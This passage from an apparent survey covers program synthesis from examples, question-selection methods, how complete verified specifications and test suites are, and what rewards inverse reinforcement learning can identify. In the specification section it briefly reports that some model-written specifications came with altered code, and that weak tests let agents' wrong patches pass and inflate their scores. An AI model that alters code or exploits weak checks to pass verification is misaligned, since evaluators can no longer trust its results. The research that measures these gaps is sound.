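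SynGuar works in two phases because the bound requires many examples when the version space is large. After the first example, the bound would have required 2,018 more. SynGuar instead kept narrowing the version space until twelve examples had reduced it to 18 programs, and then used the 137 more that the bound required, for a total of 149. By default, the first phase ends when the number of programs drops below 1/δ (here 50) or stops falling fast enough to justify more narrowing. Wang and colleagues prove that the total number of examples is at most twice what the best stopping rule of the same type would have used.

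SynGuar was tested on 16 text-editing tasks. When it set the number of examples, the synthesiser found a program equivalent to the target in all 32 runs for 14 of the tasks. With four random examples, the synthesiser failed in most runs of every task and so scored 0 out of 16, although 34 per cent of the individual runs were correct.

A second synthesiser, which can also write programs with conditions, attempted 59 tasks from a public benchmark. With SynGuar it solved 53 of them in all three runs. Without it, the synthesiser solved 36 using the few examples that came with each task, and 33 using four random examples. Wang and colleagues counted a nearly right program as a failure, which is a stricter test than the guarantee.

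SynGuar needed an average of 197 examples for the first set of tasks and 357 for the second. Few people would type in that many, so the method is better suited to cases where existing software can supply the outputs, such as reconstructing a program whose code is unavailable.

A more expressive language also takes more examples to narrow down. *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, a paper on a system that learns editing steps from demonstrations, describes this as a direct conflict with users' desire for a language that can express their task. For one task in SynGuar's results, 213 examples were enough to accept a program with no conditions, but accepting a program with one condition would have taken about 1,300, and one with two conditions about 2,400. The second synthesiser therefore looks for a program without conditions first.

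The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the sample. For the first set of tasks, Wang and colleagues generated random strings of 8 to 16 letters, digits, separators and spaces. A program that errs on at most 5 per cent of those strings could err far more often on a column of real names. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (Clymo, Manukian and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier neural synthesiser that was 97 per cent accurate on artificial examples but 38 per cent accurate on real ones.

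Clymo and colleagues also measured how often a small set of examples fits more than one program. For example, if the largest number happens to come third in all five random lists, the examples cannot distinguish "take the largest" from "take the third". Using a language for manipulating lists of numbers, they searched for programs that fitted the examples and were no longer than the intended program, but behaved differently. They found such programs for 15 per cent of the example sets produced by one established sampling method, and for 4 per cent when they used a constraint solver to find inputs that exercised varied behaviour.

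### Choosing which examples to ask about

A *distinguishing input* for two candidate programs is one on which they give different outputs. At the records desk, only situations 6, 7 and 8 are distinguishing inputs, so three well-chosen questions cover them all. If the eight situations are equally common, covering those three with randomly drawn requests would take about 15 requests on average. If each of the three makes up one request in a thousand, it would take more than 1,800 on average.

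People find it hard to think of inputs that distinguish one program from another. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes a programmer who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. After three examples, the synthesiser offers a program that ignores the first pair and returns the alphabetically first of the rest, which happens to be right in all three. To rule it out with another example, the programmer has to read and understand the code, then invent a string whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy".

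Software can instead search the version space for a distinguishing input and ask the user for the correct output. Some questions eliminate far more candidates than others. In the best case for yes-or-no questions, each answer eliminates half. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of finding where a number belongs in a sorted list. A list of 1,000 numbers has 1,001 possible positions, and repeatedly asking whether the number belongs in the lower half of the remaining positions finds the right one in at most ten questions. At this rate, 18 candidates would take five questions, and 10⁴² would take 140.

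Candidate programs are seldom ordered like positions in a list, and questions can have more than two answers. Tiwari and colleagues therefore choose the input whose output is most uncertain, meaning it has the highest Shannon entropy. Each program gives only one output for an input, so the expected reduction in uncertainty about the program equals the uncertainty about the output. An input on which all candidates agree has zero entropy, and asking about it would rule none of them out. The version space is too large to examine in full, so their method estimates the entropy from a sample of programs.

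Picking the most informative question at each step doesn't always produce the shortest series of questions. Tiwari and colleagues show that finding the shortest series is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

Sometimes no question eliminates many candidates, as in the earlier example of a target and 1,000 other rules, each of which differs from the target on a single, different input. If the user wants the target, each answer rules out only one other rule, so it takes 1,000 answers to be certain. If the user wants one of the other rules, a single example is enough, provided it uses the input on which that rule differs from the rest.

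The *teaching dimension* captures this difference. For a single target, it is the smallest number of examples that rules out every other candidate. For a whole set of candidates, it is the number that the hardest target requires. Here it is 1,000, even though the logarithm of the count is only 10. The number of bits still open can therefore be far smaller than the number of examples needed to close the gap.

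In *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples*, Drachsler-Cohen, Vechev and Yahav (2016) present SPEX, a method that asks only this minimum number of questions for rules made by combining given conditions. They note that an earlier approach, which picks any two candidates and asks about an input on which they differ, can take exponentially many questions when a linear number would be enough. SPEX instead compares candidates that are as close together as possible.

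In SPEX's worked example, the target is a square of four points on a five-by-five grid, the points whose x and y are each 1 or 2. The user starts by saying that the point (2, 2) belongs. SPEX starts with the strictest rule that fits, which has seven conditions, including "x is from 0 to 2", "x is from 2 to 4" and "x equals y". It then checks which conditions it can drop.

The conditions are hard to test separately because they depend on one another. To test "x is from 0 to 2" alone, SPEX would need a point that breaks this condition and satisfies the other six. No such point exists, because x would have to be at least 3 and also equal y, which can be at most 2. SPEX therefore queries two points that each break one further condition, (3, 2) and (3, 3). Neither belongs to the square, so the condition stays. To test "x is from 2 to 4", SPEX queries (1, 2), which does belong to the square. This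 answer removes both that condition and "x equals y".

### Multiple-choice questions

A person may still find it hard to give the output for a distinguishing input, such as a large table or a crowded photograph. Le and colleagues had already made some questions multiple choice, offering several possible outputs for a given input. They scored each question by its least helpful answer, so that a good question would leave a plausible program whichever option the user chose.

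Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, ask about types of behaviour instead of particular inputs. A question Q describes a kind of input and offers k answers, each describing a possible result. Every candidate program must agree with exactly one answer. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ contains those that agree with answer i, the *disambiguation power* of the question is

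DP(Q) = 1 − maxᵢ |Hᵢ| / |H|

A question's power is the share of candidates it is sure to eliminate, even if the user picks the answer that fits the most candidates. At the records desk, asking what should happen in situation 7 has a power of 1/2, because each answer fits four of the eight compliant policies. A broader question is when an outsider may have a confidential document: never, only with approval, only without approval, or always. Each option fits two policies, so the power is 3/4.

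Asking about the harmless situation 6 also has a power of 1/2, because this formula, like the other counts, takes no account of harm.

Barnaby and colleagues' tool, Socrates, looks for questions that have high disambiguation power and are short enough to understand. In their example, a user called Alice wants to blur every face in a photo collection except her own. She edits one photograph to demonstrate, but the edit also fits programs that leave smiling faces, blonde people or the leftmost person unblurred.

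Socrates first finds the conditions under which each pair of candidates must give different results. It combines these into a description of one scene that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for longer descriptions. Here the scene contains Alice, who is blonde, smiling and not on the left; person X, who is smiling and leftmost but not blonde; and person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. The tool then groups the candidates by what they would do in that scene, merges the groups into a few bins of similar size, and finds a short condition that separates each bin from the others. The language model GPT-4o turns the result into plain English.

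The question is who should stay unblurred: only Alice, Alice and X, Alice and Y, or none of these. If the four programs were the only candidates, each answer would rule out three of them, so the question's power would be 3/4. In practice there are many more candidates, and Socrates repeats the process until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, nested data records, image editing and image search. Each task began with two examples and a set of candidates that included the target, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. Socrates found the target in every task, usually after four to six questions. Two earlier methods, SampleSy and LearnSy, found it in 77.5 and 76.2 per cent of the table and record tasks, respectively. A third, SmartLabel, found it in 85.5 per cent of the image tasks.

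Most of these failures had the same cause. The earlier methods ask the user to label inputs from a fixed list, stop once all the remaining candidate programs agree on the whole list, and return one of those programs at random. Programs that agree on the list can still differ on other inputs, and test suites have the same weakness. For the table tasks, the list contained 75 inputs, and determinacy measured on them could reach 100 per cent while the remaining programs still behaved differently on other tables.

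Socrates reasons about inputs symbolically instead of using the list, but it expands loops only to a fixed depth, so it can miss differences that appear after more repetitions. Barnaby and colleagues confirmed by hand that the programs it returned were equivalent to the targets. On the record tasks, it asked more questions, averaging 5.6 compared with 2.6 for SampleSy and 3.4 for LearnSy, both of which were right less than 65 per cent of the time.

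Real users make mistakes. In one study, 18 computer science students correctly answered 88.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1 per cent of the questions that asked them to supply an output. The paper describes this as 38 per cent more accurate, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is 24 percentage points. Response times were similar overall.

One wrong answer eliminates the target, so even the higher figure leaves considerable room for error. If mistakes are independent, a user who is right 88.5 per cent of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for a user who is right 64.1 per cent of the time. The perfect score in the main experiment therefore measures how well Socrates chooses questions, and a person using it can expect to get the wrong program fairly often.

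### When the target is not among the candidates

Barnaby and colleagues' proof that Socrates finds the right program assumes that the candidates include it, and SPEX needs a target that its conditions can express. When such an assumption fails, a method that asks questions may stop at a wrong program without any sign of trouble. Suppose the records desk's programming language cannot mention who is asking. Only one program in that language fits the answers in situations 1 to 5, and it releases any document that is ordinary or approved by a manager. The version space has a single member because the language cannot express the alternatives, so the method has nothing left to ask. Yet the program gives outsiders confidential documents whenever a manager approves, a case the author had not decided.

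The sample bound holds even when the language can't express the target. Suppose the author decides that outsiders should never receive confidential documents, which makes the desk's only candidate wrong in situation 8. For a single candidate, with the same tolerance and confidence as before, the bound requires 79 fresh examples. If one request in eight falls in situation 8, at least one of those examples will almost certainly be such a request, and SynGuar will then report that no program fits.

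If situation 8 accounts for one request in a thousand, 79 random examples will miss it about 92 per cent of the time, and SynGuar will then accept the program. The guarantee still holds, because an error rate of 0.1 per cent is well within the 5 per cent tolerance, but every outsider with a manager's approval will get the confidential document. A tolerance strict enough to rule out this error would require more than 3,900 random examples, but an author who thought to ask about situation 8 would need only one example.

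## How many wrong programs do formal specifications and test suites let through?

A set of examples constrains a program only on the inputs it contains. A formal specification can cover every input, but it may rule out very few outputs for any of them. In the earlier example of a function that returns the largest number in a list, the postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it allows 100 as well as the correct answer, 5.

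*SpecRL* uses this function to distinguish soundness from completeness. Let P be the set of input-output pairs that the correct program produces, and S the set that the specification admits. The specification is *sound* if P ⊆ S, so that the correct program satisfies it. It is *complete* if S ⊆ P, so that it admits only pairs the correct program produces. The postcondition above is sound but incomplete. Also requiring the result to be an element of the list makes it complete for non-empty lists. In the paper, the function returns −1 for an empty list, so a complete specification also needs a clause for that case.

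A verifier such as Dafny's checks only soundness, because its proof doesn't involve outputs that the program never produces. This matters in large projects, because when a verifier checks code that calls a function, it uses only the function's specification and ignores its implementation. If a caller needs the result to be an element of the list, the verifier cannot prove this from the weak postcondition, even though the code always returns an element.

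Both properties are relative to a program, so if the program contains a mistake, a complete specification requires that mistake. Measurements of completeness therefore use a reference program to represent the target behaviour.

### Altering correct outputs

Researchers estimate completeness with *mutants*, which are deliberately altered programs or outputs. When they alter outputs, the procedure has four steps:

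1. Run the reference program on an input and record the output.
2. Change the output to a value that the program does not return for that input.
3. Check whether the specification rejects the altered pair.
4. Repeat this for other inputs and alterations, and report the share rejected.

*SpecRL* gives four altered outputs for the function that returns the largest number in a list. The weak specification in the table has the precondition that the list is non-empty, and it requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one drops the precondition and also requires the result to be an element of the list if the list is non-empty.

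| Input | Correct output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 (the sum) | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Share rejected | | | 1/4 | 3/4 |

For the records desk, the same procedure takes any compliant policy and reverses its answer in each of the eight situations in turn. The rules reject the change in situations 1 to 5 and accept it in the other three, so the share rejected is 5/8, the same as the desk's determinacy. The two measures agree because the desk has only two possible answers and the test covers every situation. They can differ when there are more possible outputs. The weak specification above does not determine the output for any list, so its determinacy is zero, but it still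 rejects one altered output in four.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, apply this procedure to specifications of Java methods. They take five inputs per method and alter each output in up to five ways. For an integer, they add or subtract 1 or 2, or replace it with 0. If T₁ is the set of altered pairs, D(T₁) the pairs on which a theorem prover reaches a verdict, and T₂ the pairs that the specification provably rejects, the *post-completeness* of the specification is

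PostComp = |T₂| / |D(T₁)|

For each pair, the prover tries to prove that the specification accepts it and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither attempt succeeds within 300 seconds, the count excludes the pair, so a slow prover doesn't make a specification look weak.

A similar score, called post-correctness, measures the share of correct outputs that the specification accepts. Two more scores measure the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits and the share of invalid inputs that it excludes. Misu and colleagues separate the scores because a specification can be too loose in one part and too strict in another. In their example, a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition that requires a lower-case letter to become a capital but doesn't require it to be the same letter, so "a" may become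 "Q". The model's precondition also excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification. Repairing it means strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition, and a single score would not show which part needs which change.

### How complete are verified specifications?

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that a Java verifier had accepted. Language models wrote 14,187 of them, and two older tools, Houdini and Daikon, produced the rest. Of the total, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, and 5.6 per cent came with code that the model had changed. Specifications with either fault scored zero on every measure. Of the 14,934 specifications scored, 65.2 per cent accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, 40.1 per cent rejected at least three quarters of the altered outputs, and 35.6 per cent did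 both.

Houdini shows how misleading a verifier's approval can be. It produced verified specifications for 94.2 per cent of the methods in one benchmark and 66.9 per cent in another, more than any language model. But only 2 per cent of its specifications on the first benchmark, and almost none on the second, met both thresholds. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7 per cent of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so any program satisfies the specification.

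These percentages are approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and the combined threshold matched their judgement of adequacy in 67 cases.

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) found a similar gap by altering programs instead of outputs. Its benchmark contains 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects, with an average of about 24 altered versions, or mutants, per method. A set of postconditions is correct if the original method never violates it while running its tests. A correct set is complete if every mutant violates it. Five language models wrote postconditions from the code, its comments, or both. The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

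| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |

Claude wrote correct specifications more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so ranking the models by correctness alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone who needs a tight specification. Extra attempts improved correctness more than completeness.

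Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had missed a mutant. In 78 per cent of them, the conditions on the returned value were too weak. One set, for a function that computes the distance between two points, required the result to be a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the points coincide. A mutant started its sum of squares at 1 instead of 0. For any two different points, it returned a wrong distance that met these conditions.

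Completeness was also lower for longer methods. With only the code as input, Claude wrote complete postconditions for 39 per cent of methods under 20 lines, 21 per cent of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 8 per cent of longer ones.

### Rewarding completeness

If a model's training rewards only verification, a specification that excludes nothing earns as much as a precise one. *SpecRL* therefore adds a reward for completeness:

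reward = 0.05 (usable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of altered outputs rejected)

A specification gets credit for a stage only if it has passed all the earlier ones. It gets no credit at all if its postcondition is always true or its precondition is always false.

One example is a function that searches a list for a name and reports whether the name is there. The specification supplied with the dataset requires only that a match exist whenever the function returns "true", so a function that always returns "false" satisfies it. This specification rejects two of eight altered outputs. An earlier training method, ReForm, gives full reward to any specification that is provably at least as strong as the supplied one. Training with ReForm produced a specification that also requires "true" when the first item matches, which rejects five of the eight. That specification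 already earned full reward, so ReForm could not reward further improvement. The model trained with *SpecRL* produced the full condition, "true" if and only if a match exists anywhere in the list, which rejects all eight.

The average gains were smaller. A model with 7 billion parameters made eight attempts at each of 232 contest programs that it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning raised the share of programs with a verified specification from 11.2 to 16.8 per cent, and the share of altered outputs rejected from 21.4 to 27.0 per cent. The paper reports these as relative improvements of 50 and 26 per cent, but both shares remained low.

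Another experiment shows why completeness needs a check on soundness, since a specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting almost everything, including the right ones. The researchers trained a smaller model without the reward for verification. Its specifications rejected 29.4 per cent of altered outputs, compared with 22.2 per cent for the same model trained with the full reward, but fewer of the specifications verified than before any reinforcement learning.

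Coding agents can also use completeness scores while they work. Misu and colleagues gave their four scores to OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of tasks on which its specification verified and met both thresholds rose from 60 to 75 per cent on one benchmark and from 25 to 41 per cent on a harder one, measured on test cases the agent had not seen. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved less, from 52 to 62 per cent and from 23 to 28 per cent. The share of Claude Code's specifications that verified on the harder benchmark fell from 68 to 45 per cent, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

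Fu, Xu and Kim (2025), in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs*, measure how complete a specification is by deleting code. Their tool removes a random part of a verified program written in Move, a language for blockchain programs, and runs the verifier again. If the program still verifies, the specification does not cover the removed part. For example, a function might return the sums of two pairs of numbers, and a deletion might make it return 0 as the second sum. A specification that constrains only the first sum accepts both versions.

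The tool then reports the unnoticed deletions to the language model so that it can strengthen the specification. This happened in only 66 of 1,071 trials and brought no noticeable improvement. Fu and colleagues conclude that specifications that verify are already comprehensive. But in their comparison with specifications written by experts, the generated ones implied only 509 of the experts' 620 clauses. Most of the missing clauses described when a function should abort. The deletion check could not help with those because the researchers had switched it on only for the component that writes conditions on results.

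### Specifications without a reference program

All these measures compare a specification with an existing program. When a language model writes a specification from a plain-language request, there may be no program to compare it with. One alternative is to generate many specifications and choose the most common, but models tend to repeat the same mistakes.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Eight of 30 attempts by the model Qwen3.6-Flash produced the same faulty specification, which accepts −1 even when such a position exists. Only five attempts were correct, so a vote would choose the faulty specification. It would accept a program that stops searching one position too early. For the list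 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting positions from zero, this program returns −1 instead of 1.

Their method tries to prevent the same mistake from winning by repetition:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. An algorithm cuts them into fragments and builds two small formal languages from the pieces. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but each specification has a different structure in each language.
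3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them, and the method accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one written in the other language.

Dai and colleagues tested the accepted specifications on correct outputs and on the outputs of 3,366 buggy programs. On HumanEval+, the accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs rejected 98.6 per cent of the buggy programs, compared with 92.8 per cent for the best alternative method. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 96.2 and 78.3 per cent. Dai and colleagues call a specification "complete" if it admits everything intended and "sound" if it admits nothing else, the reverse of the usage in *SpecRL*.

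Averaged over three model settings, a smaller share of the accepted specifications passed every check on correct outputs and rejected every buggy program: about 60 per cent on HumanEval+ and 57 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The higher figures exclude specifications that reject a correct output. They also average over buggy programs, so a specification that fails to reject one in ten still scores well.

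The method also leaves most tasks without a specification. It accepted one for 29.8 per cent of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks, whereas voting accepted one for 73.3 and 48.8 per cent. But the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39.2 and 13.0 per cent of tasks, so voting must have accepted incorrect specifications for many tasks.

Disagreement between specifications in the two languages can reveal a question that the request leaves open. One HumanEval+ task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the request doesn't define the result when the word to look for is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". Either set alone would suggest that the request determined the answer, when its author still had to choose one.

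### Test suites that accept wrong patches

A test suite is also a specification, and its compliant set contains every program that passes. When the EvalPlus study of 2023 strengthened the tests in two benchmarks of short programs, pass rates fell by 15 to 20 per cent, according to *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). More recent audits have examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. Its tests accept some incorrect solutions, and OpenAI found that some tests reject correct ones.

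*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined test-passing patches from three repair tools. Li and colleagues cite its finding that 29.6 per cent of these patches behaved differently from the developers' own fix. They count all of those as incorrect, although a problem description may permit more than one behaviour.

Li and colleagues evaluated the tests by making small changes to the developers' fix for each task and running the original tests on the altered versions. In 77 per cent of tasks, at least one altered version passed. One task requires changing how a function formats text. A second function reverses that formatting before it processes web addresses, so it has to change too. An agent's patch changed only the first function and passed, because the tests never ran the second.

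They then generated tests to close the gaps. Each new test had to accept the developers' fix, reject at least one altered version that had survived, and accept a rewritten fix with the same behaviour. Such a test supplies a distinguishing input and the correct output. This process produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, which lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 per cent. About 385 tasks had a surviving alteration, far more than received new tests. Some of the remaining alterations may have been harmless, and in other cases the method may have failed to produce a valid test.

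In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. They added tests for code that the original suites never ran, then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject those. The thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it to fifth place. Weak tests can therefore change rankings as well as inflate scores, even without deliberate exploitation.

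Yu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the tests for a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9 per cent. They succeeded for a similar share of tasks, so a benchmark that is harder for agents doesn't necessarily have better tests.

The number of patches that count as wrong depends on how one interprets the task's requirements. One task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. The new test uses other types of password and rejects all 25. Yu and colleagues treat the conversion as part of the requirement because the function that runs the database program accepts only text, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention other types of password. A stricter test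 can catch wrong patches that the original test let through, but it can also check for things that nobody asked for, which is the kind of error OpenAI found. To limit this, Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each altered patch was equivalent to the developers' fix, and loosened tests that rejected equivalent patches.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that coding agents struggle to produce strong test suites from written specifications. The benchmark covers 165 programs, with a median of 67 mutants each, and scores each suite by the share of mutants the suite rejects. It discards any test that the reference program fails, because otherwise a suite could reject every mutant with a test that no program passes.

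### What a rejected mutant shows

Rejecting a mutant shows only that a specification excludes one error. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a specification counts as catching a buggy program once it rejects one of the program's wrong outputs, even if it accepts all the others.

The score also depends on the choice of mutants. In *SpecRL*, the weak specification of the largest-number function rejected one in four of the outputs. Misu and colleagues' alterations for integers would change the correct answer 5 to 3, 4, 6, 7 and 0, and the same specification would reject three of those five. It would reject all the altered outputs if every one were too small.

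Zhang and Zhai tested this dependence. They made some mutants with fixed rules, such as reversing a condition, and others with a language model. When GPT-5 wrote postconditions from both the code and the comments of a Python method, about 15 per cent of those that rejected every mutant of one type failed to reject at least one of the other. Without the mutants written by a language model, Claude's completeness score would have been 29.4 per cent instead of 20.7. By contrast, removing any single rule changed the average score by less than one percentage point. Postconditions can therefore have a stable score within one collection of mutants and still have weaknesses that a different kind would expose.

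Scores based on altering code can also mislead. Misu and colleagues tried an older score, the share of altered versions that fail verification, on the method that swaps the case of letters. An exact postcondition scored 0.94, because two of the 33 altered versions behaved just like the original and no sound specification could reject them. An empty specification excludes nothing but scored 0.09, because the verifier could not complete a routine check on some altered code and the score counted this as a detection. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 per cent of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the altered behaviour. The older score was still useful for ranking specifications, though not for finding out what was wrong with them. Its correlation with human ratings of completeness was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for PostComp.

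All of these scores assume that the reference program is correct. Suppose the records desk already runs a program that follows the two rules but gives outsiders confidential documents without approval. Reversing its answer in situation 7 produces the refusal that the author wants, but the procedure counts that refusal as an error. A specification could get a perfect score only if it required the program to release the documents.

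## What can behaviour and preferences never reveal about a reward?

For many tasks, nobody can write a reference program or even a good scoring rule. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. To reward good driving, a programmer would have to list every behaviour that matters, such as stopping at red lights and staying off the pavement, and decide how much each counts. The alternative is to infer the reward from what people do or prefer. The data then serve as the specification, and they narrow down a set of rewards instead of a set of policies. More data of the same kind can shrink this set only so far, because different rewards can produce exactly the same data. *Partial identifiability* means that data narrow an unknown to a set but cannot single it out.

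### Rewards, returns and demonstrations

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of a task with many steps. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, whatever happened earlier. These probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. R(s, a, s′) stands for the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The *return* of a sequence of moves adds up the rewards:

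G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward from a policy that is good under it, or from demonstrations of that policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the current state, their condition is that the policy's action in every state leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition.

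A constant reward always meets this condition, because it makes every state equally valuable. If each step earns 1 and γ is 0.9, every policy has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As Martin notes in lecture slides, a constant reward therefore explains any policy. (In a task that can end early, the constant has to be zero, or the system would have a reason to finish sooner or later.)

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, no matter how many there are.

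### Changes that leave no trace

The simplest undetectable change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This scales every return by that number, so the same policies remain optimal.

*Potential shaping* moves reward from one step to another. It uses a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number (zero for a state in which the task ends). The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

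*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates shaping with three states. A system can go from the start to the finish directly or through a middle state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is −10 in the middle state and zero in the other two.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to finish | 5 | 0 | 5 |
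| start to middle | 2 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | −7 |
| middle to finish | 4 | −(−10) = 10 | 14 |

The route through the middle has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 before shaping and −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 after. The added terms cancel because the 10 arrives one step later than the −9, and the discount reduces it to 9. The direct route has a return of 5 in both cases. On longer routes, the potential of each state along the way cancels the same way. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

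Engineers use shaping to make training easier. University of Edinburgh lecture slides give the example of a chess program that earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its designers might add 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. These bonuses can change the best way to play, since a player who could win at once might score more by collecting pieces first. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 by restricting the bonuses to potential shaping, which never changes the optimal policies. Nobody can therefore detect potential shaping by watching an optimal player.

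*Redistribution over successor states* changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3 all have the same average, so the action is equally attractive in each case. The reward for a move that never happens can take any value.

Optimal behaviour also reveals little about the options that a person rejects. In the three-state example, the direct route could be worth 5 or −1,000,000, and an optimal system would go through the middle either way. An ideal clerk at the records desk who always refuses outsiders asking for a confidential document without approval would behave the same whether the penalty for a wrong release was 100 units or a million. If demonstrations never enter some part of the environment, the rewards there can vary too, as long as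 they don't make it worth going there.

### When is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. They treat a data source as a function f from rewards to the data that each reward would produce with unlimited sampling. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards belong to the same class, and no amount of data from that source can separate them. An intended use of the reward is another function, g, such as "the best policies in this environment". The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

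f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A system can therefore act correctly without finding the true reward. Both rewards in the three-state table lead it through the middle, so confusing them does no harm if the system only has to choose a route. Confusing them would matter if we wanted to know whether the person enjoys the first leg, which one reward values at 2 and the other at −7. Further processing of the same data can't settle that question, because anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f.

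A constant reward makes all actions equally good, so it gives no guidance. Whether it fits an optimal demonstration depends on what the learner assumes about ties. If the demonstrator may choose any one of several equally good actions, the constant reward always fits, and Skalse and Abate prove that such demonstrations may not reveal which policies are optimal. If the demonstrator instead takes every optimal action at least some of the time, a constant reward would lead to every action appearing in every state. Seeing a person always take the same route would then rule it out.

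People also make mistakes, which can be informative. A common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, or noisy rationality, in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the best expected return available after the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. In the three-state example, the two routes have returns of 5.6 and 5. If β is 1, the person takes the middle route about 65 per cent of the time and the direct route about 35 per cent. An observer who knows β can calculate the difference of 0.6 from these frequencies, so the direct route can't be worth −1,000,000. Shaping and redistribution remain undetectable because neither changes the differences in Q between actions.

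If β is unknown, the observer can't detect scaling either. A difference of 0.6 with a β of 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 6 with a β of 0.1. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β still leads to a reward that ranks all policies correctly in the same environment.

Another method is to show people two *trajectories*, which are records of the states and actions in a run, and ask which is better. In the noisy version of this model, the probability of preferring trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 is

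exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

If people can compare any two fragments of trajectories, including an empty one, they can compare the first leg of the journey with doing nothing. This comparison distinguishes a reward of 2 from a reward of −7, so it detects shaping. Comparisons of complete trajectories don't detect shaping if all possible starting states have the same potential.

The table summarises what Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data from a single environment. The results for the noisy cases assume that the learner knows β.

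| Data | What remains unknown | Enough to find an optimal policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisily rational policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal starting potentials, and rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |
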